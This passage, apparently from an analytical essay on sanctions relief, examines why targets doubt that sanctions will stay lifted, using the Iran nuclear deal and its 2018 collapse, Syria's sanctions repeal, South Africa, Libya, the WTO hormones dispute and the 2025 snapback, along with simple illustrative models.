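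Iran did take in about $8 billion of foreign direct investment, and the French energy company Total signed a $4.8 billion contract in July 2017 to develop an offshore gas field with Chinese and Iranian partners. By September 2017, the Iranian foreign ministry counted 273 foreign banks with links to Iranian ones. But the national oil company had signed 33 memoranda of understanding with 28 companies by June 2017 and turned only four of them into contracts. Unemployment rose, and Rouhani had promised more than he could deliver. Disappointment with the deal was one of several causes of the protests that broke out across Iran in December 2017.

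Much of the Iranian business that banks refused was legal, so officials who wanted the deal to succeed had reason to call them over-cautious. But the banks stood to make only a modest profit from it, and a mistake could cut off their access to dollars. After the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, the banks that had stayed out because they expected sanctions to return looked prudent.

The banks' behaviour also complicates the formula in the previous section, which treats the yearly value of relief (b) and the risk of reversal (h) as separate. When third-country firms think a reversal is likely, they hold back at once, so relief is worth less to the target even in years when the sender keeps its word. Growth in Iran had stalled by the summer of 2017, almost a year before the United States withdrew. The Trump administration had meanwhile put nearly a hundred Iran-related people and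 firms on its sanctions lists over missiles, human rights and support for armed groups. In July 2017, President Trump reportedly urged other leaders at the G20 summit to stop doing business with Iran. Iran said this violated the deal, because the parties had promised to avoid policies specifically intended to hurt normal trade with Iran, but the administration disagreed.

### The withdrawal of May 2018

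Trump had promised as a candidate to dismantle the deal. In office he at first certified Iran's compliance under INARA, at his advisers' urging, and continued the waivers. In October 2017 he refused to certify, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Congress did not use its fast-track procedure for reimposing sanctions. On 12 January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers again but warned that he would leave the deal by mid-May unless European allies agreed to fix its "terrible flaws". Talks with Britain, France and Germany seemed close to a compromise, but Trump judged the progress insufficient and announced the withdrawal on 8 May.

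Trump's decision suggests that INARA mattered less to the deal's end than Carroll's commentary for the Stimson Center implies when it argues that the act enabled a withdrawal without cause. Sanctions relief continued after Trump refused to certify the deal and ended only when he stopped waiving the sanctions, which he could have done without INARA.

The administration based its case for withdrawal on flaws it saw in the deal, not on Iranian cheating. BuzzFeed News' *Trump Has Announced That The US Is Leaving The Iran Nuclear Deal* quotes the president as calling the deal "defective at its core" and unable to prevent an Iranian bomb. He objected that some of the nuclear limits would expire between 2026 and 2031 and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. *President Trump Withdraws the United States from the Iran Deal* (2018) records that the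 IAEA verified Iran's compliance in all four of its 2017 reports. By the start of 2019, the agency had verified it thirteen times since January 2016. Iran twice produced slightly too much heavy water in the first year, but Crisis Group found no technical infringements after that. In December 2018 a senior State Department official said there was "nothing to suggest they're not in compliance".

The United States gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind down their business, depending on the sector. On 7 August sanctions returned on gold, metals, cars and dealings in the Iranian currency. Sanctions on oil, shipping, insurance and banking followed on 5 November, when the Treasury listed more than 700 people and entities, about 300 of them new. Total was among the companies that left Iran. American officials estimated that by 5 November over 100 major companies had left or cancelled planned investments,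 costing Iran tens of billions of dollars.

Iran's oil exports fell from 2.7 million barrels a day in June 2018 to 1.9 million in September. International Crisis Group estimated that by the end of the year the United States had removed about a million barrels a day from the market, as much as the Obama administration had removed with international support. U.S. sanctions also required buyers to hold Iran's oil earnings in accounts that Iran could use only for imports from the buyer's country. The rial lost nearly 70 percent of its value between March and September, and inflation reached almost 35 percent in December. Sanctions were only part of the cause. Iran had kept its exchange rate too high for six years, and its banks already held many bad loans before the United States left the deal.

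### Why Europe could not preserve the relief

Colin Kahl, an official in the Obama administration, recalled that Iran had expected the Security Council, the EU and other countries to restrain the United States, because a president who broke the deal would isolate himself and not Iran. Diplomatically, this is roughly what happened, as the other parties all stayed in the deal and protested. But sanctions relief depended on thousands of companies, and their governments could not order them to trade with Iran.

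The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 law, forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. In August 2018 the EU extended it to the sanctions the United States was reimposing on Iran. A company could still leave Iran for commercial reasons, and the risk of losing the American market was a strong one. Companies that complied with the American sanctions could face European penalties, but a large company would usually fear the American penalties more.

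In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company called INSTEX so that trade could continue without payments crossing between Europe and Iran. A European firm that owed money for Iranian goods would instead pay a European firm that was owed money by Iran, and a counterpart in Iran would match debts there in the same way. This required trade in both directions, but Europe had stopped buying oil, Iran's main export. INSTEX also gave European exporters no protection if the United States decided to punish them. According to a Stimson Center commentary, European companies would not risk their American markets, and trade with Iran shrivelled. INSTEX completed its first transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its owners dissolved it in 2023.

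The episode is relevant to any assurance that depends on a coalition, because partners can keep their own promises and still fail to deliver the benefit if one member can threaten the firms that would provide it. Sherman had believed that the number of parties made it harder for any one nation to unravel the deal, but Pauly concludes that this view underestimated the effect of secondary sanctions.

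### Iran's response

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the withdrawal while preparing to exceed them. In June 2018 Khamenei ordered preparations for a large increase in enrichment capacity, and Iran reopened a plant that makes the gas for centrifuges and built a factory for centrifuge parts. These steps did not break the deal, but they reminded the Europeans what might happen if they failed to replace some of the sanctions relief Iran had lost.

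In May 2019 the United States stopped exempting the countries that still bought Iranian oil. Iran then began to break the deal's limits one after another. It let its stock of enriched uranium grow and restarted enrichment at Fordow, a plant dug into a mountain. It raised enrichment to about 4.5 percent, then to 20 and eventually to 60, and it produced uranium metal. Most of these steps were reversible, and Pauly reads them as counterpressure. Iran also struck a Saudi oil facility and harassed ships in the Persian Gulf. In January 2020 the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior generals.

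Pauly regards the return of sanctions as a natural quasi-experiment. Iran made concessions between 2013 and 2015, when its oil exports bottomed out at just over a million barrels a day. After 2018 exports fell to that level again and then below half a million, but this time Iran responded with defiance. He argues that Iran responded differently because it lacked assurance that compliance would end the sanctions. He says exports reached the earlier low in mid-2018, which looks too early because they were still 1.9 million barrels a day that September, but this does not affect the comparison.

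A bigger difficulty with the comparison is that the demand had also changed. The Trump administration listed at least a dozen demands covering missiles, regional policy and the nuclear programme, and some of its officials openly wanted the regime to fall. In the compliance condition, C had risen along with r. Iran could also hope that the 2020 election would produce a president who lifted the sanctions without further concessions, which lowered t. All these changes favoured defiance, so the episode fits Pauly's theory but doesn't show how much the lost assurance contributed to Iran's defiance.

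The Biden administration opened talks in Vienna in 2021 to revive the deal, with other governments carrying messages between the American and Iranian delegations. By the sixth round the negotiators had reportedly settled most questions about inspections, nuclear limits and sanctions. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said his government wanted to be sure that no other American president would repeat what Trump had done. According to the *New York Times*, Iran asked for that assurance in writing. A senior American official called it "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make."

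The talks broke off in June 2021, shortly before a conservative president, Ebrahim Raisi, took office in Iran. They resumed that November but ended without agreement, and in 2022 Biden called the deal dead. Pauly argues that the demand for a guarantee shows assurance had become the main obstacle. That is probably right for the summer of 2021, but demanding something the other side cannot give is also useful in bargaining, because the other side may offer something else instead.

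### Two readings of the withdrawal

On one reading, the United States punished Iran for nothing Iran had done. Inspectors had confirmed that Iran had met the demand, and the sanctions came back anyway. Michael Goodyear's *Pulling the Iran Deal* argues that the withdrawal was very likely illegal under treaty and trade law. Carroll makes the more practical objection that the deal imposed no serious penalty on the United States for leaving, while Iran stood to lose a lot from an American exit.

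Defenders of the withdrawal can reply that one government had made a political bargain and a later government left it. Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty because he lacked the votes. In a poll after he announced it, 33 percent of Americans approved and 45 percent disapproved. The senators had told Iran's leaders in their letter that the next president might not honour the deal, and Trump campaigned on leaving it. On this view, Iran knew the promise might last only as long as the Obama administration when it accepted the deal, and the United States was free to drop terms it had come to regard as bad.

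The defenders' account explains why the withdrawal was legally and politically possible, but it does not make the assurance any better. Trump objected to terms the United States had already accepted, so Iran could not have kept the relief by complying more carefully. A reversal reduces the value of relief to the target equally whether it comes from bad faith or from an election. The relief lasted about two years and four months. With the previous section's invented numbers (relief worth 10 a year, discounted at 5 percent), that is worth about 22, compared with 200 for permanent relief and 45 for what the target gives up by conceding. Iran did recover some of what it had conceded by enriching again.

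What other targets should infer from the withdrawal depends on its cause. If the United States breaks promises whenever it can, no American assurance is worth much. If the problem is that only one political party supported the deal, an agreement backed by both would deserve more trust. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since the withdrawal fits both.

The 2018 withdrawal did not end Iran's willingness to deal with the United States. Khamenei ruled out talks during the Trump administration's pressure campaign, but Iran was negotiating again, indirectly, within months of Biden taking office. Khamenei's statements are a poor measure of what changed, because he was already calling the Americans untrustworthy before he allowed the 2015 deal. The terms Iran sought are a better measure. In 2015 it had settled for waivers and lists of names to be removed from sanctions,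 but by 2021 it wanted a promise that would bind future presidents. The withdrawal may not fully explain this shift, because Iran's nuclear programme had also advanced by then and its government was changing hands. The United States issued and revoked an oil licence for Iran in 2026, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the withdrawal on more recent talks.

The only bargain the two governments reached in the following years was much smaller. In 2023 Iran freed five Iranian-American dual nationals and slowed its stockpiling of highly enriched uranium, while some of its frozen oil money moved from South Korean banks to Qatar. A target that doubts long-term promises might well prefer such an exchange, since it depends less on what a future president decides. But war broke out in Gaza that October, and as of May 2024 Iran had been unable to use the money.

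## Legal form and certification: who can lift sanctions and who decides that the target has complied

By 2021 Iran wanted a promise of sanctions relief that would outlast the president who gave it. Some legal forms of relief are harder to undo than others, and a target can hold out for one of these. The target also has reason to ask who will decide whether it has complied, because a sender that judges this for itself can withhold relief, whatever its legal form, by finding that the target has not done enough.

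### How hard each form of relief is to undo

In the United States, the legal forms of sanctions relief range from a licence, which one office can withdraw, to a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

| Form | Who grants it | Time to grant it | What a successor needs to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | OFAC | Days | A notice from OFAC, as with the Iranian oil licence of 2026 |
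| Waiver | The president or secretary of state, within limits set by statute | Days or weeks | Nothing, if the waiver has an end date and nobody renews it |
| Revoked executive order | The president | Weeks | A new order |
| Repealed statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president | Months or years | A new statute to restore the same law, but often only an executive order to restore similar sanctions |
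| Ratified treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | Often years | Usually a notice of withdrawal, which presidents have given without a vote in Congress |

The forms further down the table take longer to grant, but they don't give the target proportionally more protection. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and freeze assets or ban transactions the same day. Even if Congress repeals a sanctions statute, a later president can use this power to impose much the same penalties.

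Repeal still helps the target because it ends the executive's duty to impose sanctions and removes the dates on which waivers must be renewed. Suppose a waiver must be renewed every 180 days, and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of happening. The chance that relief survives eight renewals, or about four years, is only 66 percent, which means a risk of reversal of about 10 percent a year. With the invented numbers used earlier (relief worth 10 a year, discounted at 5 percent), that risk cuts the value of relief from 200 to about 65.

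A ratified treaty would have given Iran only modestly more legal protection than the 2015 nuclear deal, although the Republican senators who wrote to Iran's leaders that year implied that a treaty would have been safer. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and he did not ask Congress to vote. Congress can also override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute.

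The main protection a treaty gives the target is probably political. A president nearly always needs senators from both parties to reach the required two-thirds vote, so the next president is less likely to have campaigned against the agreement. Repealing a sanctions law with votes from both parties gives the target some of the same protection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests that such support can fade, though it took 29 years.

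### Syria's route from waiver to repeal

Syria went through most of these forms in fifteen months. The United States had listed it as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1979 and added other sanctions in the following decades. The Caesar Syria Civilian Protection Act of 2019 (the Caesar Act) required secondary sanctions on foreigners who did certain kinds of significant business with Syria, for example with its government or oil industry. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 13 May 2025, President Trump announced that he would lift the sanctions.

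Just Security's *Caesar Act Repeal and the Syria Sanctions Removal Report Card* describes what followed. Ten days after the announcement, OFAC issued General License 25, which permitted business with the new government, and the State Department waived the Caesar Act for 180 days. On 30 June Trump ended the national emergency over Syria and revoked six executive orders, and OFAC took 518 names off its lists. In November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, replaced the waiver with a suspension. To do so he had to certify that Syria met seven conditions, on matters such as chemical weapons and the return of displaced people, whereas the waiver had required him to certify only that it served national security.

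The suspension required a stricter finding, but it too lasted only 180 days. According to Just Security, investors held back under both measures because they did not know whether the sanctions would return. Congress repealed the Caesar Act on 18 December 2025, seven months after Trump's announcement.

As part of the repeal, the US Congress required the president to report within 90 days, and then every 180 days for four years, on whether Syria is doing eight things. These include fighting Islamic State, upholding the rights of minorities, refraining from unprovoked attacks on its neighbours and prosecuting serious abuses. The president must also tell the Syrian government what he finds, so it should learn where he thinks it falls short. If he cannot certify compliance for two reporting periods in a row, he "may consider" targeted sanctions on individuals, which his existing powers already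 allow.

An earlier, harsher Senate amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, would have stated Congress's view that the Caesar sanctions "should be reimposed" after two failed certifications. That statement would not have bound the president, but a bank deciding on a ten-year loan would have had to take it seriously. The enacted version keeps some pressure on Syria without setting a date on which the old sanctions might return.

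The repeal did not bring the banks back, because Syria was still on the terrorism list. Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria's Economic Reintegration* (2026) attributes their reluctance to actual and perceived legal risk, including the fear of lawsuits if money reached people who carried out attacks. The designation affected small transactions too. Mueller's *Rubio makes it official* (2026) reports that Nokia had to wait for an American licence before completing a $30,000 sale of telecoms equipment to Syria's parliament.

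Trump notified Congress on 8 July 2026 that he intended to remove Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism. His notice began a 45-day review. *Syria says end of US congressional review clears key hurdle* (Alioglu and Chouiref, 2026) reports that, according to a Syrian foreign ministry adviser, the end of the review changed nothing by itself. The secretary of state still had to make a formal decision and publish it, which Rubio did on 24 August. *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (Dalatey, 2026) reports that the Syrian government called the designation the last major impediment to investment.

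Some of the relief still takes weaker forms than repeal. OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026) lists two older statutes, on Syria's conduct in the region and on chemical and biological weapons, whose restrictions the government has waived but Congress has not repealed. According to the same document, the government also keeps its emergency and export-control powers. A future president could therefore reimpose sanctions on Syria in several ways without Congress. Repeal of the Caesar Act mainly protects Syria from a president who forgets, hesitates or wants to avoid a fight over renewal.

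Syria shows how legal forms differ, but it is a poor test of whether the United States keeps its promises to adversaries, because the government that got the relief had overthrown the one the sanctions were meant to punish. The new government also had supporters in both American parties, which Iran has lacked.

### Renewal rules and defaults

A default rule determines what happens to sanctions when the sender's members cannot agree. EU sanctions usually lapse unless renewed, so those who want to keep them must win the vote. The economic sanctions on Russia come up for renewal every six months, and any one of the 27 governments could end them by refusing to renew. Security Council sanctions without an end date stay in force until the Council decides to lift them. Under Resolution 687, which set the terms for Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, lifting the sanctions required a new decision, which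 any permanent member could veto.

This example shows how much the default can matter to the target. Suppose five governments impose sanctions together, and each decides independently whether it wants to continue them. Each has a 95 percent chance of wanting to continue if the target defies them and a 20 percent chance if it complies. As before, the sanctions cost the target 100 (S), complying costs it 45 (C), and t and r are the chances that sanctions continue after defiance and after compliance.

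| Rule | t | r | (t − r)S | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lapse unless all five renew them | 0.77 | About 0 | 77 | Comply |
| Sanctions continue unless all five end them | About 1 | 0.67 | 33 | Defy |
| Sanctions lapse unless all five renew them, and one government is the target's friend | 0.24 | About 0 | 24 | Defy |

When ending sanctions requires unanimity, one reluctant government can keep them in place. Each of the five governments is quite likely to keep its word, but the target knows that at least one will probably be reluctant. A renewal rule removes this problem but weakens the threat, because the target can also escape sanctions by defying the demands and waiting for one government to drop out. In the last row, the friendly government has only a 30 percent chance of voting to continue sanctions after defiance, and the target prefers to defy and wait.

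Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the EU did face the problem of a member friendly to the target when Hungary repeatedly threatened to block renewals of the sanctions on Russia. In December 2025 the EU took its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets off the six-month renewal cycle, using an emergency economic power that requires only a qualified majority. This protected the threat from a single veto, but it slightly weakened the assurance that the freeze would end, because the freeze no longer expired every six months unless renewed.

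Whether sanctions should expire or continue by default depends on the sender. A group whose members all oppose the target can safely adopt a rule that sanctions expire unless renewed, and gains a lot from it. A group with a member whose support is uncertain may have to choose between a threat that could collapse and a promise of relief that the target won't believe. It could ease this tradeoff by requiring a large majority, rather than unanimity, both to renew and to end sanctions.

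### Conditions written into the statute: South Africa

Congress can also write the conditions for ending sanctions into the law that imposes them. It did so in the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986*, which it passed over President Reagan's veto. The Act banned, among other things, new American investment in South Africa and imports of its uranium, coal and textiles. According to the US Code, section 311 provided that these sanctions would end if South Africa's government met five conditions.

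The South African government had to release Nelson Mandela and others held for their political beliefs or without trial, end the state of emergency, lift the ban on political parties, and allow people of all races to take part in politics. It also had to repeal the Group Areas Act, which controlled where people could live, and the Population Registration Act, which classified them by race. Finally, it had to agree to negotiate in good faith with representatives of the black majority.

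South Africa's parliament repealed the last of these laws in June 1991. On 10 July President George H. W. Bush concluded that the government had taken all the steps on the list. *Executive Order 12769* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991) states that the sanctions "have terminated" and directs agencies to act accordingly. The Act already provided that the sanctions would end once those steps were taken, so Congress did not have to vote again, and opponents would have needed a new law to keep the sanctions in place.

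The promise of relief in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act was much stronger than the one in the Caesar Act. Syria could meet the Caesar Act's seven conditions and still get only 180 days of relief. Once South Africa met its five conditions, the sanctions ended, and Congress could not add another demand without passing a new statute.

But the list still left room for argument. Mandela's party, the African National Congress, said that the government still held political prisoners and that Bush had acted too early. The Act let the president decide whether the conditions had been met, and no independent body had the job of settling the dispute. Bush had been vice-president in the administration that opposed the Act, so he had reason to read the conditions generously. A president who wanted to keep the sanctions could have cited the same prisoners as grounds for doing so.

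Other penalties ended later. The UN arms embargo remained until 1994. Congress repealed the rest of the Act in 1993, but the repeal took effect only on 8 June 1994, when the president certified that a government elected on a non-racial basis had taken office (US Code, 2020). Bush could end the federal sanctions with one finding, but he could not lift the restrictions that many American states, cities and private institutions had adopted. Congress urged them to drop these restrictions, according to a note in the US Code's *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

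It is hard to say how much the list influenced South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, who had many other reasons to abandon apartheid. But the sender did end sanctions soon after the target took the last step on a published list, over the objections of people who had supported them.

### Choosing a certifier

Bush was judging compliance with his own government's demands. When the sender also certifies compliance, it can interpret a vague condition however it likes. The target may reasonably suspect that a sender with other complaints will find the evidence incomplete. The sender benefits from this arrangement because it does not have to trust anyone else's judgement about its own security.

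An inspectorate has less stake in the outcome than a political body and usually knows more about the subject. Under the Iran deal, however, the IAEA's findings determined only when relief began. The US president could stop renewing the waivers without any finding that Iran had cheated, so the agency's favourable reports gave Iran no protection in 2018. A target that wants relief to last should ask for the same certifier to have a say in any decision to end it.

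Inspectors also do best with things they can count or seal. They can verify the number of centrifuges in a hall, but not whether a government has given up supporting terrorism. The sanctions on Libya combined demands of both kinds.

### Libya and Resolution 1192

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The United Kingdom and the United States charged two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over, disclose everything it knew, accept responsibility for its officials' actions and pay compensation. France demanded cooperation over the 1989 bombing of a French airliner, UTA flight 772, which had killed 171 people. All three governments wanted Libya to prove by its actions that it had renounced terrorism. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them in 1993.

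The demands were so entangled that Libya could have handed over the suspects and got nothing for it. In August 1998 the British and American governments offered a trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. In Resolution 1192 the Security Council welcomed the offer and limited the conditions for suspension to two. Sanctions would be suspended immediately once the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reported that the suspects had arrived for trial and that Libya had satisfied the French investigators.

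The Council did not have to vote again, so no permanent member could veto the suspension. One of the two conditions was settled within weeks. The United Nations' *Letter dated 5 April 1999 from the Secretary-General* (1999) mentions that France had written to Annan on 13 October 1998 to say he could report its condition as met. That left only the suspects' arrival, which anyone at the airport could confirm.

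The handover still took more than seven months. Libya raised legal and political questions about it, and the UN's chief lawyer, Hans Corell, went through the legal ones with a Libyan team in October and November. Annan visited the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, in December, and then asked South Africa and Saudi Arabia to help. A clear trigger dealt with Libya's doubts about the sanctions, but Libya also had to consider what might happen at the trial.

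Corell accompanied the suspects on a UN aircraft that landed in the Netherlands at 9.45 a.m. New York time on 5 April 1999. Annan sent his letter, and the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1999) puts the suspension at 2 p.m. the same day. In a press statement, members of the UN Security Council (1999) noted that the measures had been "effectively suspended".

Some of Libya's supporters thought this was too informal. The African states and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted a resolution that would put the suspension "on a sound legal basis", and the Islamic Group and the Arab League made similar requests. A resolution would have been harder to dispute later, but it would also have needed a vote, and the trigger was useful because it avoided one.

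The Council had asked Annan to report within 90 days on Libya's compliance with the remaining demands, so that it could lift the sanctions altogether. On 30 June he reported that Libya had on the whole satisfied France's requests, but that on the British and American ones he was "not in a position to provide any factual information". Libya could help the court or pay damages only during and after the trial, which the judges had just postponed, possibly until February 2000. Annan could pass on Libya's promises to cooperate and its many statements against terrorism, but he could not certify them as compliance.

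The Council lifted the sanctions in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay compensation. The United States kept its own sanctions until 2004.

Libya spent more than four years under suspended sanctions, and the Council never reimposed them, which should encourage a target that doubts it will get any relief. The suspension came quickly because its condition was narrow and visible, and the certifier had almost nothing to interpret. The broader demands had no such trigger, so Libya had to wait for a trial, a settlement and another vote before the Council lifted the sanctions.

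### The duty to stop and the burden of proof

International law contains a general duty to end some penalties, called countermeasures, once the target complies. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty, but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 53 says countermeasures "shall be terminated as soon as the responsible State has complied" with its obligations.

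The article helps a target less than it seems to. It does not cover penalties that were already legal, such as ending aid or refusing trade that no treaty guarantees. The obligations it refers to include repairing the damage, so a target that has stopped its violation may still owe compensation. Above all, the articles create no court or inspection body to decide when the target has complied. The state imposing the penalty decides for itself. If it decides wrongly, it is breaking the law, but the target may have nowhere to prove this.

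The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a forum for deciding whether a target has complied, and a dispute over beef shows how much that helps. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was known at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO ruled in 1998 that the ban lacked a proper risk assessment. When the EC kept the ban, the WTO authorised retaliation in 1999, and the United States put extra tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year. Canada retaliated on a smaller scale.

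In 2003 the EC passed a new directive that kept the ban but claimed a scientific basis for it. The United States and Canada did not think this was enough and left their tariffs in place. In November 2004 the EC began its own case. USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* summarises the EC's complaint that the United States had failed to end its retaliation and had decided unilaterally that the new directive was still a violation.

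WTO rules allow retaliation only until the offending state has "removed" the measure at fault. The American Society of International Law's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* describes how the judges disagreed over the consequences. The first panel held that the United States and Canada must either withdraw their tariffs or start a new case about the EC's directive. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, ruled in October 2008 that removal means "substantive removal", so replacing one law with another does not by itself end the penalty. According to InforMEA's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008), the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the EC had not established a breach, because nobody had shown that the offending measure was gone.

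In practice, retaliation could continue until a WTO proceeding settled the question. According to a summary by National Chengchi University in Taiwan, one of the parties was supposed to take the matter to a compliance panel, which checks whether a state has carried out a ruling. If the state under penalty brings the case, it must describe its new measure and explain how this fixes the fault. *Suspensions*, a commentary on the ruling, credits it with resolving the open question of how to handle such disputes once retaliation has begun.

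Both sides could find fault with this. The EC had changed its law but still faced sanctions. The United States and Canada objected, according to the WTO (2008), that the ruling obliged either side to start a compliance case without delay once a state claimed to have complied, which they called an onerous burden on members with limited resources.

The Commission's articles favour the target more on this point. They require a state to suspend countermeasures if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both parties. But the parties to the beef case disagreed about whether the breach had ceased, so even this rule would not have settled what they should do in the meantime.

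It is reasonable to make the target prove its compliance, because it knows most about its own conduct and could otherwise escape sanctions by passing a cosmetic law. The drawback is delay. Suppose a target complies but must wait four years for certification. In the earlier example, a patient government that values permanent relief at 200 would lose about 36 from the delay, and would still find it worthwhile to give up something worth 45. A government that discounts the future at 20 percent a year values immediate relief at 50 but relief in four years at only about 22, so it would refuse. Slow certification therefore does most harm to impatient targets, unlike the risk of reversal, which does most harm to patient ones.

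Four years after the EC began its case, the Appellate Body had still not decided whether the new directive complied with WTO rules. It faulted how the panel had chosen its scientific experts and said it could not complete the analysis itself. The parties settled in 2009, when the EC agreed to import a quota of hormone-free beef and the United States agreed to phase out its tariffs. This dispute was between rich trading partners with a working court and fairly little money at stake. A target that expects a harder dispute should want a deadline for the certifier and a rule for what happens to the penalty if the certifier misses it.

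## Re-imposition clauses and relief revocable at will

A sender may agree to lift sanctions only if it can bring them back quickly when the target cheats. A clause that allows this makes relief easier to grant, because the sender risks less and its leaders can answer critics at home. But it may also make the target, and the companies that would trade with it, less sure that the relief will last.

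Whether the clause helps on balance depends on when the sender would use it. As before, let h be the yearly risk that relief ends although the target still complies. Let v be the chance that relief ends within a year if the target breaks its commitments. Cheating puts at risk roughly (v − h) times the value of the target's relief, and that value also shrinks as h rises. The table uses the same invented numbers as before (relief worth 10 a year, discounted at 5 percent).

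| Way back to sanctions | v | h | Value of relief | What the target risks by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, rarely misused | 30% | 5% | 100 | 25 |
| Quick, rarely misused | 90% | 5% | 100 | 85 |
| Quick, and used at will | 90% | 50% | 18 | 7 |

A sender that can end relief at will punishes violations just as reliably as a sender with a quick re-imposition clause that it rarely misuses. But its target has less than a tenth as much to lose by cheating, because the target expects the relief to disappear anyway. A target that would gain 20 from cheating would cheat only in the last row.

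### How snapback works

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal came with an unusually strong re-imposition clause, which diplomats call snapback. The clause is in Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal and agreed to end its earlier sanctions. The American representative pointed to the "snap-back" system when the Council adopted the resolution, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal* describes the aim as deterring Iran from breaking its obligations.

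The word "snapback" does not appear in the Iran nuclear deal. Brookings' *Countering misconceptions about sanctions snapback* suggests that including it would have been hard to negotiate and harder for Iran to justify at home. The newspaper Iran Daily still insists on the term "Dispute Resolution Mechanism" and calls the alternatives media buzzwords.

A complaint was supposed to go through the deal's own dispute process before it reached the Council. *Iran sanctions, snapback and grandfathering*, by the lawyers Reynolds, Newcomb and Campbell, describes the stages. A joint commission of the parties had 15 days to settle the matter, and foreign ministers could take another 15. A three-member advisory board could then give a non-binding opinion within 15 days, and the commission had five days to consider it. The lawyers put the total at 35 to 50 days, or longer if the parties agreed to extensions.

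The resolution, which the United Nations published in full, then provides for these steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification.
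4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The Council votes on whether to keep the relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no. The Council could still "decide otherwise", but only by another resolution, which a permanent member could also veto. The complaining state could stop the process by telling the Council that the other side had resolved the issue.

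As a participant in the deal, Iran could also complain about the other participants, but it had nothing to gain from a Council vote under the clause. If it notified the Council that the United States had broken its promises and the vote failed, the sanctions on Iran would return. Its only real remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments.

### The attempt of 2020 and the return of sanctions in 2025

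Nobody completed the process in the deal's first years. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran had exceeded the nuclear limits. They later suspended it (Crowell & Moring, *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA*).

In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback. In a document circulated to the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that the resolution gave "the United States" by name a fixed right to do so, and that withdrawing from a non-binding political arrangement could not alter that right. According to a memorandum published by Just Security (2020), the attempt was unlawful because the United States had explicitly ended its participation. Most Council members rejected the American claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The dispute exposed a gap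 in the clause, which let any "participant" trigger snapback but did not specify whether a state that had left the deal still counted as one.

The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, and it had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. The Europeans had offered to extend the resolution for a limited time if Iran met certain conditions. In a letter dated 27 August, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) dismissed the offer as a way to extract concessions and insisted that the resolution expire on schedule.

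The snapback clause's expiry date probably influenced the timing of the European decision. Resolution 2231, which contained the clause, was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. An end date limits how long a target lives under the threat, but as it approaches, the sender has to either use the clause or let it expire.

On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, while nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The unusual voting rule still decided the outcome, because under the ordinary procedure nine votes would have been just enough to impose new sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. A week later Russia and China proposed delaying the return of sanctions by six months, and again got four votes. The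 sanctions came back at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 27 September.

Russia and China called the European notification invalid, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its dispute process. Iran made the same case at greater length in its letter. It said it had begun the process on 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal, and that the parties met twice that summer without solving the problem. It considered its later breaches of the limits a lawful remedy. On this view, the Europeans' 2020 complaint was a "remedy against remedy", and a party cannot punish another for responding to an earlier breach. According to the letter, the Europeans replied that Iran had begun the process only in July 2020 and that the other parties had never recognised an earlier attempt.

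Iran was openly far above its limits, so the dispute was mainly about who had broken the deal first. Inspectors could measure the uranium, but they could not decide whether the American withdrawal excused exceeding the limits. Iran's argument that it did is fairly strong for its first small steps in 2019, which were easy to reverse. It is harder to accept for enrichment to 60 percent, but no neutral body was responsible for deciding where a permissible response ended.

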